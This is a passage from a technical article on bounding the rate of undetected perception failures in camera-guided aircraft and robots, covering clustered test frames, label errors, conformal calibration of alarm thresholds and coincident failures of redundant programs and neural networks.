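Engineers can also bound the error rate and the miss rate separately and multiply the two bounds, but this gains nothing on the same test data.

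Suppose a test of 3 million demands contains 300 perception failures and the predictor detects all of them. Direct counting gives 0 undetected failures, so the 3/n bound is 1 in a million demands.

Bounding the product with 95% confidence requires a 97.5% bound on each factor. The error rate was 300 in 3 million, and its upper bound is 336 in 3 million. The predictor missed 0 of the 300 failures, which gives an upper bound of 1.2% on the miss rate. The product is about 1.4 in a million, which is worse than the 1 in a million from direct counting. Even if engineers knew the error rate to be exactly 1 in 10,000, a 95% bound of 1% on the miss rate would give the same result as direct counting. Both methods rely on the same 300 failures, which are the only test data that show whether the predictor misses any.

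Splitting the calculation helps when engineers can get additional failures from another source. They might search old recordings for failures or stage them in a simulator, then run the predictor on the results. If they collect 3,000 failures and the predictor catches every one, the bound on the miss rate falls to 0.12% and the product to about 1.4 in 10 million. Direct counting would need about 22 million demands for the same bound.

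The saving depends on the collected failures being like those in service. Suppose 1 real failure in 200 is of a kind that the collection lacks, such as a patch of fresh tar that the network takes for the centre line, and the predictor always misses it. The joint probability is then at least 5 in 10 million, more than three times the calculated bound. There is a 22% chance that the original 300 failures would include none of that kind, leaving the problem unnoticed. Kläs and colleagues avoid this in their stop-sign example by estimating the detection rate from the 200 or so failures in the same representative test set, but as a result their factored calculation saves no testing.

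### Neighbouring frames are not separate samples

Errors in neighbouring camera frames tend to come together, yet the Clopper-Pearson formula treats every frame as fresh evidence.

The taxiing network's errors cluster strongly. In *Case Study*, an earlier study of the same network, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues searched 13,885 images for patterns of neuron activity that went with errors. The most common pattern for heading errors over 5 degrees matched 558 images, which came from 30 unbroken sequences, the longest with 65 frames. For distance errors over 1 metre, the most common pattern matched 403 images in 24 sequences. The 558 images are therefore closer to 30 independent observations than to 558, and possibly fewer than 30, since several sequences may come from one run along the taxiway.

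Suppose the 3,333 misread headings clustered in the same way, about 19 to a sequence, and the guard either caught or missed each sequence as a whole. They would then count as about 180 independent errors, and the bound on the miss rate would rise from 67% to 72%. Clustering has a far greater effect on a test with no undetected failures. If such a test had 3,000 independent frames, the bound would be 1 in 1,000 frames, but if the frames came from 60 runs of 50 frames each, the test would show only that undetected failures occur in at most about 5% of runs.

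Berk and colleagues describe the same problem for radar and laser sensors in cars and distinguish two causes. Rain gusts, low sun or a poorly reflecting object affect the sensor for a few seconds and produce several errors in a row. Weather lasts for hours and changes the error rate. They count each run of errors from a short effect as one event and ignore runs too short to affect the car. To account for weather, they divide the test time according to how often each condition occurs in use. Their example region has 65% sun, 15% rain, 15% cloud and 5% snow, so 5% of the test driving has to take place in snow.

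The simplest remedy is to treat each run as one demand. A run counts as one undetected failure if, at any point, perception fails and the predictor doesn't raise an alarm in time for the fallback to help. The bound is then per run, like the budget. The runs still have to be independent. Sixty runs on one wet afternoon share the same clouds and puddles, so a cautious engineer would count them as one day's evidence and test on more days.

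If the safety argument needs a rate per frame, engineers can resample by run. From 60 recorded runs, they draw 60 at random, allowing repeats, and compute the joint probability from all the frames in the runs drawn. They do this several thousand times and take the value below which 95% of the results fall as the bound. Keeping each run whole preserves the clustering. The bound is only approximate, and the method fails when the test data contain no undetected failures, because every resample has none either and the bound is zero. In that case, 3 divided by the number of runs is the right starting point.

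Clustering can also make test data less independent of training data. The earlier TaxiNet study used 13,885 images for finding patterns and 2,777 for testing, while the later one used 5,554 for the guard's rules and 11,108 for testing. Both sets total 16,662, which suggests that the two teams divided the same pool differently, although neither paper confirms it. If the pool was split image by image, many test images had near-copies among the images used to build the guard, which would make the guard look better than it is. Assigning each whole run to either training or testing prevents this.

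### Auditing silent frames

A simulator provides the true state for every frame, but on a real taxiway someone has to establish it. Labeling only the frames that set off an alarm saves effort but misses every undetected failure, because those failures occur only on frames without an alarm.

Yang and Wang propose a feedback loop that logs each violation the monitor detects and uses the log to improve the detector and the monitor's rules. Their monitor missed two failures, in which the detector had confidently classified pedestrians as something else, such as a statue. They write that the logged data from these events would lead directly to a better rule. That could happen in their test because the simulator recorded where the pedestrians were, but on the road the loop would have logged nothing because the monitor would not have detected a violation.

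The remedy is to also label a random sample of the frames where the predictor raises no alarm. Suppose an aircraft records 1 million frames that are far enough apart to be independent. The predictor raises an alarm on 10,000 of them, and labelling these reveals 4,000 perception failures. With no labels for the other 990,000 frames, the count of missed failures is zero, so the miss rate appears to be 0%.

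Engineers now label 3,000 silent frames, chosen at random:

| Failures found in the audit | Estimated undetected failures | Upper 95% bound | Estimated miss rate | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 990 | 0% | 20% |
| 6 | 1,980 | 3,900 | 33% | 49% |

If an audit of 3,000 silent frames finds no failures, the full set of silent frames could still contain 990 undetected failures, compared with 4,000 detected ones. Showing that the predictor misses at most 5% of failures would require auditing about 14,100 silent frames and finding no failures.

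Labelling silent frames whose anomaly scores fall just below the alarm threshold finds more failures but does little to tighten the bound. Suppose 90,000 silent frames have scores near the threshold and 900,000 have low scores, and engineers audit 1,500 from each group. The first sample contains 30 failures, so the estimate for that group is about 1,800. The second contains none, but at 97.5% confidence its group could still hold about 2,200. Any failures in this group are ones to which the predictor wrongly gave low scores, and only a random sample of low-scoring frames can bound their number.

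### Wrong labels

When undetected failures are rare, even a small share of wrong labels can outnumber them. Suppose the true probability of an undetected failure is 1 in 100,000 per frame and 1 label in 1,000 is wrong. A test of 1 million frames then contains about 10 undetected failures and 1,000 wrong labels.

Some wrong labels make a correct estimate look like a failure. Engineers can correct these by rechecking each apparent undetected failure, at most about 1,000 frames in this example. Other wrong labels agree with a wrong estimate, so the failure never enters the count. Rechecking only the apparent failures cannot reveal these cases, so it can only lower the count.

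Kläs and colleagues expect labelling mistakes and network mistakes to coincide, because images that are hard for people to label are often hard for the network too. They therefore assume that every wrong label hides a network failure. In their stop-sign test of 100,000 images, with a target failure rate of 0.002 at 99.99% confidence, the network may miss at most 148 signs if the labels are perfect. If 1 label in 1,000 may be wrong, the limit drops to 63.

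Under that assumption, the rate of wrong labels adds to the bound on the failure rate, and more testing cannot reduce it. With 1 wrong label in 1,000, no number of test images can support a bound below 1 in 1,000 without further evidence about the hidden failures. The same arithmetic applies to checking the labels as to any other test, so showing that at most 1 in 100,000 is wrong would require rechecking 300,000 of them by a reliable method and finding no mistakes.

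For the aircraft, an instrument with a known maximum error is a better source of labels than human judgement. If a satellite positioning system is accurate to 0.2 metres and the error tolerance is 1 metre, engineers can count every estimate more than 0.8 metres from the measured position as a failure. The count will include some estimates that were within tolerance, but it will not leave out a real failure as long as the instrument meets its specification.

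## Setting the alarm threshold to guarantee a miss rate

The counts so far measured the miss rate at a given alarm threshold. Engineers can also start from the miss rate they need and derive the threshold from it, usually by conformal calibration. This method sets the threshold from the ranking of the predictor's scores on known failures. It requires no assumptions about how the scores are distributed or how good the predictor is.

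### Ranking known failures

Suppose engineers have 99 perception failures, each from a different run, that were not used in training the predictor. They set the alarm threshold at the fifth-lowest anomaly score the predictor gives these failures. The predictor raises an alarm at that score or above, so it would have missed four of the 99.

If a new failure comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The predictor misses it only if it scores below the fifth-lowest of the old failures, which puts it in one of the five lowest places. The chance of that is 5%.

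The general rule follows in the same way. Let n be the number of known failures and δ the chosen level, and set the threshold as high as possible while missing no more than a share δ of the known failures. At most δn of them then score below the threshold. The new failure can fall between or on either side of these, so at most δn + 1 of the n + 1 places lead to a miss:

P(silent given failure) ≤ (δn + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1).

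With 99 failures and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is 6%. The actual figure is 5%, because 5% of 99 is 4.95 and the predictor can miss only a whole number of failures. Luo, Zhao and colleagues proved this bound for warning systems in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances Using Conformal Prediction* (2023).

"The same source" means that every order of the 100 failures is equally likely, which statisticians call exchangeability. Neighbouring frames from one run do not meet this condition, and neither do simulated failures if real ones look different.

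The term 1/(n + 1) is also the lowest miss rate that n failures can guarantee, because a new failure may score below the lowest known score even when the threshold is set there. Guaranteeing a 5% miss rate takes at least 19 failures, and guaranteeing the 0.5% budgeted for one run takes at least 199. With fewer failures, the guarantee holds only if the alarm is raised every time.

### What a guarantee for one calibration set costs

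The 5% miss rate is an average over random draws of both the 99 known failures and the new one. But engineers have only one set of 99, and they apply the same threshold to every later failure. If the fifth-lowest score in their set happens to be high, the miss rate stays above 5% for as long as they keep that threshold. This happens with about 44% of calibration sets.

If the failures are independent, the Clopper-Pearson formula bounds the miss rate from a single set of known failures. A threshold at the fifth-lowest score misses 4 of 99 known failures, which gives an upper 95% bound of 9.0%. The formula is valid even though the engineers used the same failures to set the threshold, because they fixed the rank before seeing any scores.

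| Threshold, with 99 known failures | Miss rate on average | Upper 95% bound for one set |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 1% | 3.0% |
| Second-lowest | 2% | 4.7% |
| Third-lowest | 3% | 6.2% |
| Fifth-lowest | 5% | 9.0% |

To guarantee a 5% miss rate for one set with 95% confidence, the engineers have to move the threshold down from the fifth-lowest score to the second-lowest and accept more false alarms. The minimum number of failures also roughly triples, from 19 to 59 for a miss rate of 5% and from 199 to 598 for 0.5%.

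Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) demonstrate the problem in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, using a toy example with a target of 5%. The conformal predictors met the target on average over many data sets, but many individual predictors did not. The researchers call reducing the share of such predictors "non-trivial", but for a single threshold on a fixed score, choosing a lower rank is enough.

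### A planner that always has a way out

An alarm helps only if the machine can still reach safety. To ensure this, Sinha and colleagues' controller computes two plans at each step, one that pursues the task and a fallback whose later steps use only measurements such as the aircraft's speed. The fallback must end in a recovery set, a set of states in which the machine can stay safe without perception, such as standing still on the runway. It must get there despite any disturbance within known limits and any perception error within the tolerance.

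Both plans begin with the same action, which the controller carries out before planning again. If the predictor raises an alarm at the next step, the machine has already completed the first step of the old fallback plan and can follow the rest of it, ignoring the new estimate. If there is no alarm, the rest of the old fallback plan, followed by staying in the recovery set, is still a valid fallback, so the controller always has one. Sinha and colleagues use this argument to prove that the machine stays safe if it starts with a valid fallback plan and perception stays within the tolerance until the alarm.

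They tried the planner on a simulated drone that had to cross a road. If vision failed, the drone had to land on either side of the road, not on it. The drone slowed before the road and crossed only once the controller had found a plan for landing on the far side. With a simpler controller, which looked for a landing plan only after vision had failed, the drone came down on the road. The simulations used a perfect predictor, so they tested only the planner.

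### Only the first failure in each run

The proof requires an alarm no later than the first perception failure of a run. Sinha and colleagues therefore use only the anomaly score at the first failure in each calibration run, which also avoids the problem of clustered errors. Runs without a failure provide no score, so n is the number of calibration runs in which perception failed.

During calibration, a supervisor that knows the aircraft's true position replaces the predictor and starts the fallback at the first failure. The calibration runs are therefore as safe as the planner, and the aircraft uses the same controller as it will in service.

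In service the predictor checks every frame, so it may raise an alarm before the first failure. This creates a gap in the proof. Sinha and colleagues compare the failures in calibration with the failures in service that had no earlier alarm, and they treat the two groups as identical if conditions are unchanged. But if the score climbs gradually before most failures, early alarms will end most of those runs, and the remaining failures will mainly be sudden ones, which may have different scores.

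A simpler argument closes the gap. Imagine that the predictor runs during a supervised run but only logs its alarms. Any run that would end in an undetected failure in service would go exactly the same way under supervision until that failure, because there is no alarm to change its course. Undetected failures are therefore no more common in service than supervised runs in which the predictor is silent at the first failure. This gives

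P(failure and silent) ≤ P(failure) × (δ + 1/(n + 1)),

where P(failure) is the share of supervised runs in which perception fails.

### The end-to-end theorem

Sinha and colleagues' own theorem is, in the terms used here,

P(harm) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + D.

It covers the first term of the three-term bound and takes the other two, a failed fallback and a broken assumption, to be zero.

D, the total variation distance between the distributions of failures in calibration and in service, accounts for changed conditions. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions. If 3% of failures in service are of a kind that never occurs in calibration and the rest are unchanged, D is 0.03 and the bound rises by 3 percentage points. Engineers cannot calculate D from calibration data alone, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it has no tight bound without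 further assumptions. They set it to zero when the controller and the mix of environments stay the same.

The theorem omits P(failure). The proof gives the joint probability as the miss rate times P(failure), but the next line drops P(failure), which in effect sets it to one. The resulting bound is valid but loose. In the budget for one run, a miss rate of 0.5% gave a joint probability of 0.005%. The theorem would give 0.5%, which is fifty times the target for harm from all causes.

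Because the theorem's bound leaves out P(failure), engineers can use it without knowing how often perception fails. If rain becomes twice as common and failures double, the bound still holds as long as the mix of failures stays the same. To get the tighter figure, engineers have to include P(failure) and find an upper bound for it.

### The test in a flight simulator

Sinha and colleagues tested the complete system in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator. They trained the perception network on 40,000 images of clear mornings. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line, the tolerance was 1.3 metres and 7 degrees, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The anomaly score was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on clear mornings tends to reconstruct other scenes badly, which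 gives them higher scores.

Every run began in clear weather. In a third of them, on average, one of seven disturbances set in after 13 to 19 seconds and built up over 5 seconds. The disturbances included darkness, rain, snow and motion blur, and ranged from barely visible to almost blinding. The team used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing.

The measured miss rate stayed below δ + 1/(n + 1) at every level tested. False alarms were close to zero even with that bound set at 5%. With the bound at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and it would have left the runway without the fallback in more than 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped.

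The method raised almost no false alarms, but that result depends partly on the test conditions. Two-thirds of the runs took place entirely in the clear weather the autoencoder was trained on, where its scores should be low. At an airport with many kinds of harmless but unfamiliar weather, the same threshold could cause the aircraft to stop far more often.

The number of failures also limits how low a miss rate the team can guarantee. If perception failed only in the runs with a disturbance, the 100 calibration runs contained at most about 33 failures. With 33 failures, the lowest possible guarantee is 1/34, or about 3%. To guarantee 0.5%, even only on average, the team would have needed 199 failures, and so about 600 runs.

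### Building the deadline into the calibration

An alarm at the first perception failure is early enough for Sinha and colleagues because their planner always has a fallback ready, but a human pilot needs time to react. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that warns test pilots to abort a manoeuvre on an aircraft whose exact behaviour is still unknown. In the simulated manoeuvre, the pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other, for one second each way. A run becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the alarm has to come at least 0.25 seconds before that.

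For each unsafe calibration run, they therefore record the score 0.25 seconds before the violation. Setting the threshold by rank among these scores limits the share of unsafe runs without a timely alarm. The same step works for a camera-guided aircraft that needs two seconds to brake, provided that the images two seconds before the deadline contain some sign of the danger.

A linear model first predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead from its last three readings. The monitor's score then measures whether the predicted state is closer to the nearest stored unsafe example than to the nearest stored safe one.

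Feldman and colleagues built the monitor ten times, each time with 50 unsafe runs, and tested it on 500 simulated flights. Averaged over the ten sets, the miss rate stayed below the chosen level. With one of the alternative scores they tried, the average went slightly above that level, which they attributed to averaging only ten sets. The miss rate for a single set varies much more than the average. For a threshold set by rank on 50 held-out failures with a target of 5%, the true miss rate has about a 28% chance of exceeding 5%.

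All the scores had the same guarantee on misses but differed in how many safe flights they interrupted. The two-stage score interrupted fewer than a score that made the same comparison without the prediction step. The score that interrupted the fewest used the predicted sideways acceleration directly, but that is possible only when engineers can write the safety limit as a simple formula.

### Bounds that allow training on the same data

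Conformal calibration sets aside failures that the predictor has not trained on. Farid and colleagues use a different theory, called PAC-Bayes, that lets the same data serve for both training and the bound. Before training, engineers choose a prior, here a probability distribution over the weights of the predictor's network. Training shifts this distribution, and the machine draws its predictor from the result. With probability at least 1 − ε over the choice of training data,

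true error ≤ training error + √((KL + ln(2√N/ε)) / 2N).

N is the number of training environments, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior. When a network memorises its training data, its training error is low, but training has usually moved the distribution far from the prior, so the bound stays high. Unlike conformal calibration, which gives an average guarantee, this bound holds with high probability for the engineers' single data set.

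However, the bound is loose. With 10,000 environments and 95% confidence, the square root is at least 2% even if training changes nothing. By comparison, a fixed predictor that made no errors in 10,000 fresh environments would have an upper bound of 0.03% on its error rate.

They tested the predictor mainly on a drone that avoids obstacles using depth images. A run counts as a failure if it ends in a collision, whatever the cause, so the predictor monitors vision and control together. They used 10,000 simulated environments to train the prior and another 10,000 for the bound. In the harder of two settings, they placed extra obstacles where the drone could not see them from its starting point.

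| Setting | Runs ending in a collision | Bound on wrong predictions | Wrong in simulation | Wrong in 15 real flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 |
| Hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 |

All three wrong predictions in the real flights were false alarms. The predictor correctly predicted all 11 collisions that would have happened, but with only 11 cases, the upper 95% bound on the miss rate is 24%.

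The bounds in the table count misses and false alarms together, so a useless predictor can score well. Farid and colleagues construct an example in which 1 run in 8 fails and the predictor with the fewest errors never raises an alarm. They therefore derive separate bounds for the miss rate and the false alarm rate, and these bounds were fairly close to the rates measured in simulation. The penalty in the miss-rate bound is divided by the share of runs that fail, so it grows as failures become rarer. For a perception system that fails in 1 run in 100, most of the training data would do little to tighten the bound.

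### Thresholds set on successful runs

Failures can be dangerous or expensive to collect, so many recent monitors for robots are calibrated on successful runs instead. The ranking argument then applies to successes. Setting the threshold so that at most 5% of successful runs exceed it limits false alarms but not misses. A predictor that outputs random numbers could meet the 5% limit while missing 95% of failures.

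*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents one example, FIPER, a monitor for robots that learn from human demonstrations. FIPER combines a score for unfamiliar camera images with one for uncertainty in the robot's planned actions, and raises an alarm only when both are high. The team calibrated it on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. They prove a bound on the probability of an alarm during a successful run, and state that this bound does not cover the recognition of failures.

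The bound covers two of the three kinds of threshold tested with FIPER. Averaged over five tasks, FIPER missed 28% of failures with one of these, 41% with the other, and only 9% with the third kind, which varies over time. But with the third kind it raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs.

Even the two covered thresholds had false alarm rates of 16% and 13%, above the average target of 5.5%. The bound applies to successes under the original conditions, but the tests also included successes with altered objects and positions. Römer and colleagues also reused the training runs for calibration, which the proof does not allow.

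In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) train their detector on both failed and successful runs but set its threshold on successful runs alone, so their guarantee, too, covers only false alarms. They could have held back some failed runs to calibrate the miss rate, because one of the robot-control models they monitored succeeded in only 51% of its runs.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor et al., 2026) compares two thresholds for detecting from images when a simulated vehicle has reached a target. A threshold that balanced misses and false detections missed 17% of these events. A threshold set by conformal calibration, which ranks the events themselves, missed only 7%, but the share of detections that were wrong rose from 13% to 21%.

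### A weak predictor with a valid guarantee

Calibrating the threshold on failures guarantees the miss rate of any predictor, however poor. A weak predictor gives some failures low scores, so the threshold has to be low enough to catch them, and many harmless situations then set off the alarm too.

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) measured this effect on a real robot arm. The arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either full of rice or empty, and a monitor has to stop the arm before rice spills. One version of the monitor uses only a camera, which cannot show whether the bottle is full. The other also uses a touch sensor on the gripper. Before calibration, the camera-only version estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one.

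Kim and colleagues calibrated both versions on 50 spills with a target miss rate of 12%. The camera-only version then had to stop the arm whenever it predicted a 2% chance of a spill, while the version with touch could wait until 24%. Each version went through 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one:

| Monitor | Spills it failed to prevent | Harmless movements it stopped |
|---|---|---|
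| Camera only | 14% | 82% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 40% |

The two monitors have equal miss rates, both close to the target, so a reader cannot tell from the guarantee alone which one is better.

In the extreme case where the score is unrelated to failure, a threshold that catches 95% of failures also raises an alarm in 95% of harmless cases. At the fallback failure rate in the per-run budget, that would mean about 95 fallback failures per 100,000 runs, while the target allows 10 harmful runs from all causes.

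## Why perception and its predictor fail together

A failure predictor is often weakest on the same images that perception gets wrong, so the two fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Software engineers studied this problem in the 1980s with pairs of ordinary programs, and much of their theory carries over to neural networks.

### What the two components share

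Most predictors for a camera-guided aircraft receive the same image as the perception network. If low sun washes out the centre line, the image no longer contains the information, and even a separately developed predictor cannot recover it.

Some predictors also share part of the perception network. TaxiNet's guard tests the values of neurons inside that network, so it can use only the information that the earlier layers preserve. If those layers respond to a strip of fresh tar as they do to a painted line, the neuron values look normal and the guard raises no alarm.

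Training perception and its predictor on the same recordings gives them the same gaps, but the effect depends on the kind of predictor. A predictor trained on examples of failures will probably miss any kind of failure that is absent from the recordings. An anomaly detector, such as the autoencoder in Sinha and colleagues' flight simulator tests, may even benefit from sharing the recordings, because it flags scenes unlike them, and perception often fails on those scenes.

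Gaps in the labels are harder to work around. If annotators never marked badly worn paint as part of the centre line, the perception network learns to ignore it. A predictor trained on the same labels to recognise the network's errors then learns to classify this omission as correct.

Finally, some situations are hard for any method. Fog, for example, obscures the view of a second camera as well as the first, even if the second comes from another manufacturer and uses a network built by another team.

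### Why separate development is not enough

The theory began with N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program to the same specification and the system uses the majority output. The method was expensive, so for a long time it was used mostly in safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and that people have started to experiment with them.

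Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, assumed the best case, in which chance alone decides which programs the teams write and no team influences another. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that teams might write that fail on x. This is the difficulty of the input. On any one input, two programs chosen at random fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

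P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Otherwise, two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though neither team influenced the other. When one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

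Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin shows tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Overall, each coin shows tails half the time, but both show tails in 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 26% of tosses, rather than the 25% expected if the coins were independent.

The gap is much larger when nearly all inputs are easy and a few are very hard, as one would expect for reliable software. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five kinds of input. No program fails on the first kind, which makes up 99% of inputs, and between 10% and 70% of programs fail on each of the others. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and two randomly chosen programs both fail on 0.37%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on only 0.0034%, about 110 times less often.

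These results are averages over all the pairs that teams might have built. The two components in a particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs. The theory therefore gives engineers a reason to expect dependence, but they have to measure its strength in their own system.

### The fog example

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to programs developed by different methods, each with its own difficult inputs. This version suits a perception network and its predictor, which perform different tasks. The predictor's difficulty in a given situation is the probability that it would miss a perception failure there. The probability that perception fails and the predictor misses it is then the average error rate times the average miss rate, plus the covariance of the two rates, as in the formula from Popov and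 Strigini in the first section.

Take an airport with fog on 1% of demands:

| Weather | Share of demands | Error rate | Miss rate | Undetected failures per million demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 0.1% | 5% | 50 |
| Fog | 1% | 20% | 60% | 1,200 |
| Average or total | 100% | 0.299% | 5.55% | 1,250 |

The probability that perception fails and the predictor misses the failure is 0.00125. Multiplying the average failure rate by the average miss rate gives 0.00299 × 0.0555 = 0.00017, which is about 7.5 times too low. The difference of 0.00108 is the covariance between the two rates across weather conditions. Fog accounts for 96% of the undetected failures. The predictor misses 42% of all failures, although its miss rate averaged over weather is only 5.55%.

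The total is correct only if 60% is the share of real failures in fog that the predictor misses. If engineers measured the predictor on failures staged evenly across foggy images, they would overlook differences within fog. Suppose half the fog is thin, with an error rate of 5% and a miss rate of 30%, and half is dense, with rates of 35% and 90%. The averages are still 20% and 60%, but undetected failures occur on 16.5% of foggy demands instead of 12%.

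Littlewood and colleagues expect such hidden covariance to be positive in most cases, because similar demands tend to cause similar problems for both designers. They suggest that a regulator multiply the two rates within each condition and treat the sum of the results as a "claim limit". The developer should not be allowed to claim a joint probability below that limit, but the true value may well be above it.

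### Predictors that are good where perception is bad

The covariance is negative when the predictor works best in the conditions where perception works worst. Suppose engineers replace the predictor in the fog example with one designed to recognise fog. It misses only 5% of failures in fog but 20% in clear weather. Its miss rate averaged over weather is 19.9%, more than three times that of the old predictor. Even so, the joint probability drops from 0.00125 to 0.0003, which is half the new product of the average perception failure rate and the average miss rate.

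Littlewood and Miller showed that two methods can in theory fail together less often than independence predicts, and Littlewood and colleagues advise designers to aim for this. Among methods that are equally good on average, they recommend choosing a pair whose strengths lie in different kinds of demand. They also warn that a very different method may be so much worse overall that the combined system fails more often.

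Little evidence shows that designers can achieve negative covariance. Littlewood and colleagues mention one experiment with a negative correlation, but its programs contained deliberately planted errors, and they call the case "rather contrived". They see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. If someone could justify it, the product of the averages would be a safe upper bound.

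Perception can fail on familiar images as well as unusual ones, so an anomaly detector, though a natural choice of predictor, can miss some failures. For example, a worn centre line in ordinary sunshine may mislead the network and still produce a low anomaly score.

### An experiment with 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other.

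Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. Two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. At least three failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected.

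The published counts also show how much depends on the choice of checker. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Three of the Irvine programs would have made very different checkers for it:

| Checker | Its own failures | Failures shared with program 8 | Share of program 8's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 20 | 936 | 323 | 100% |
| Program 22 | 9,656 | 36 | 11% |
| Program 24 | 260 | 0 | 0% |

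Program 20 failed every time program 8 did. Program 22 was the least reliable of the 27, yet it worked correctly on 89% of the inputs where program 8 failed. A checker's failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how many of another component's failures it would catch.

About half of the 45 faults affected more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of limited numerical precision. Others overlooked that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain these mistakes.

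### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), an advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In a later UCLA study of six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

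Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that what matters is whether programs fail on the same inputs, not whether they contain identical faults. Many of the joint failures in their experiment came from seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. They found no sign that the UCLA study had tested whether failures were independent.

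The reply presents the critics' case through selected quotations, but it also cites a separate experiment that is harder to dismiss. In that NASA-led study, four universities produced 20 programs, which the team ran on 921,000 inputs. The team, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, again rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. A better process may well reduce the number of shared faults, but nobody in the dispute had data showing that it makes the remaining failures independent.

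Redundancy still reduced failures in the experiment. Groups of three programs that voted on the output failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, compared with 0.07% for single programs. If failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on about 0.0001%. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied, and their longest program had only 1,004 lines.

### Neural networks trained separately

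Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help …?*, asked the same question about neural networks. They were motivated by self-driving cars but ran their experiments on handwritten characters and small photographs of animals and machines, so the results are only indirect evidence about networks that detect road users.

They measured dependence by the correlation between the errors of two networks. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both networks fail on exactly the same images. For two components that each fail with probability p and have correlation ρ,

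P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

When failures are rare and their correlation ρ is much larger than each component's failure probability p, the probability that both components fail is roughly ρp. The correlation is then close to the fraction of one component's failures in which the other also fails, so at a correlation of 0.01, adding a second component can reduce failures at most a hundredfold.

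Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same or different training images, architectures and starting weights. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. Training on separate sets of images lowered the correlation, but it also made each network less accurate. The last two columns below follow from the formula above and the published averages, on the assumption that both networks in a pair err equally often:

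| Images | Training data | Correlation | Error rate | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Same | 0.71 | 8.8% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Letters | Different | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Photographs | Same | 0.73 | 27.7% | 22% | 7.7% |
| Photographs | Different | 0.66 | 33.9% | 26% | 11.5% |

Joint errors were no less common for letters despite the lower correlation, and they became more common for photographs. A designer who looks only at the correlation would choose the wrong pair of networks. A predictor that compares the two networks' outputs would do somewhat better than these figures suggest, because it could still raise an alarm when the networks are wrong in different ways.

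The most worrying result for failure predictors is that two networks tend to make the same confident errors. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. The correlation between the networks' errors was close to 1 for the most certain group, even when the networks were trained on different data, and about 0.25 for the least certain. A predictor based on the network's uncertainty tends to miss confident errors, and a second network would seldom catch them either. Wrong labels may explain part of this correlation, since two networks that classify a mislabelled image correctly are both counted as wrong.

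They also tried to make the networks' errors more independent by penalising each network during training for repeating the other's mistakes. A mild penalty lowered the correlation for letters to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A very strong penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3 but reduced the average accuracy of the single networks from 91% to about 72%.

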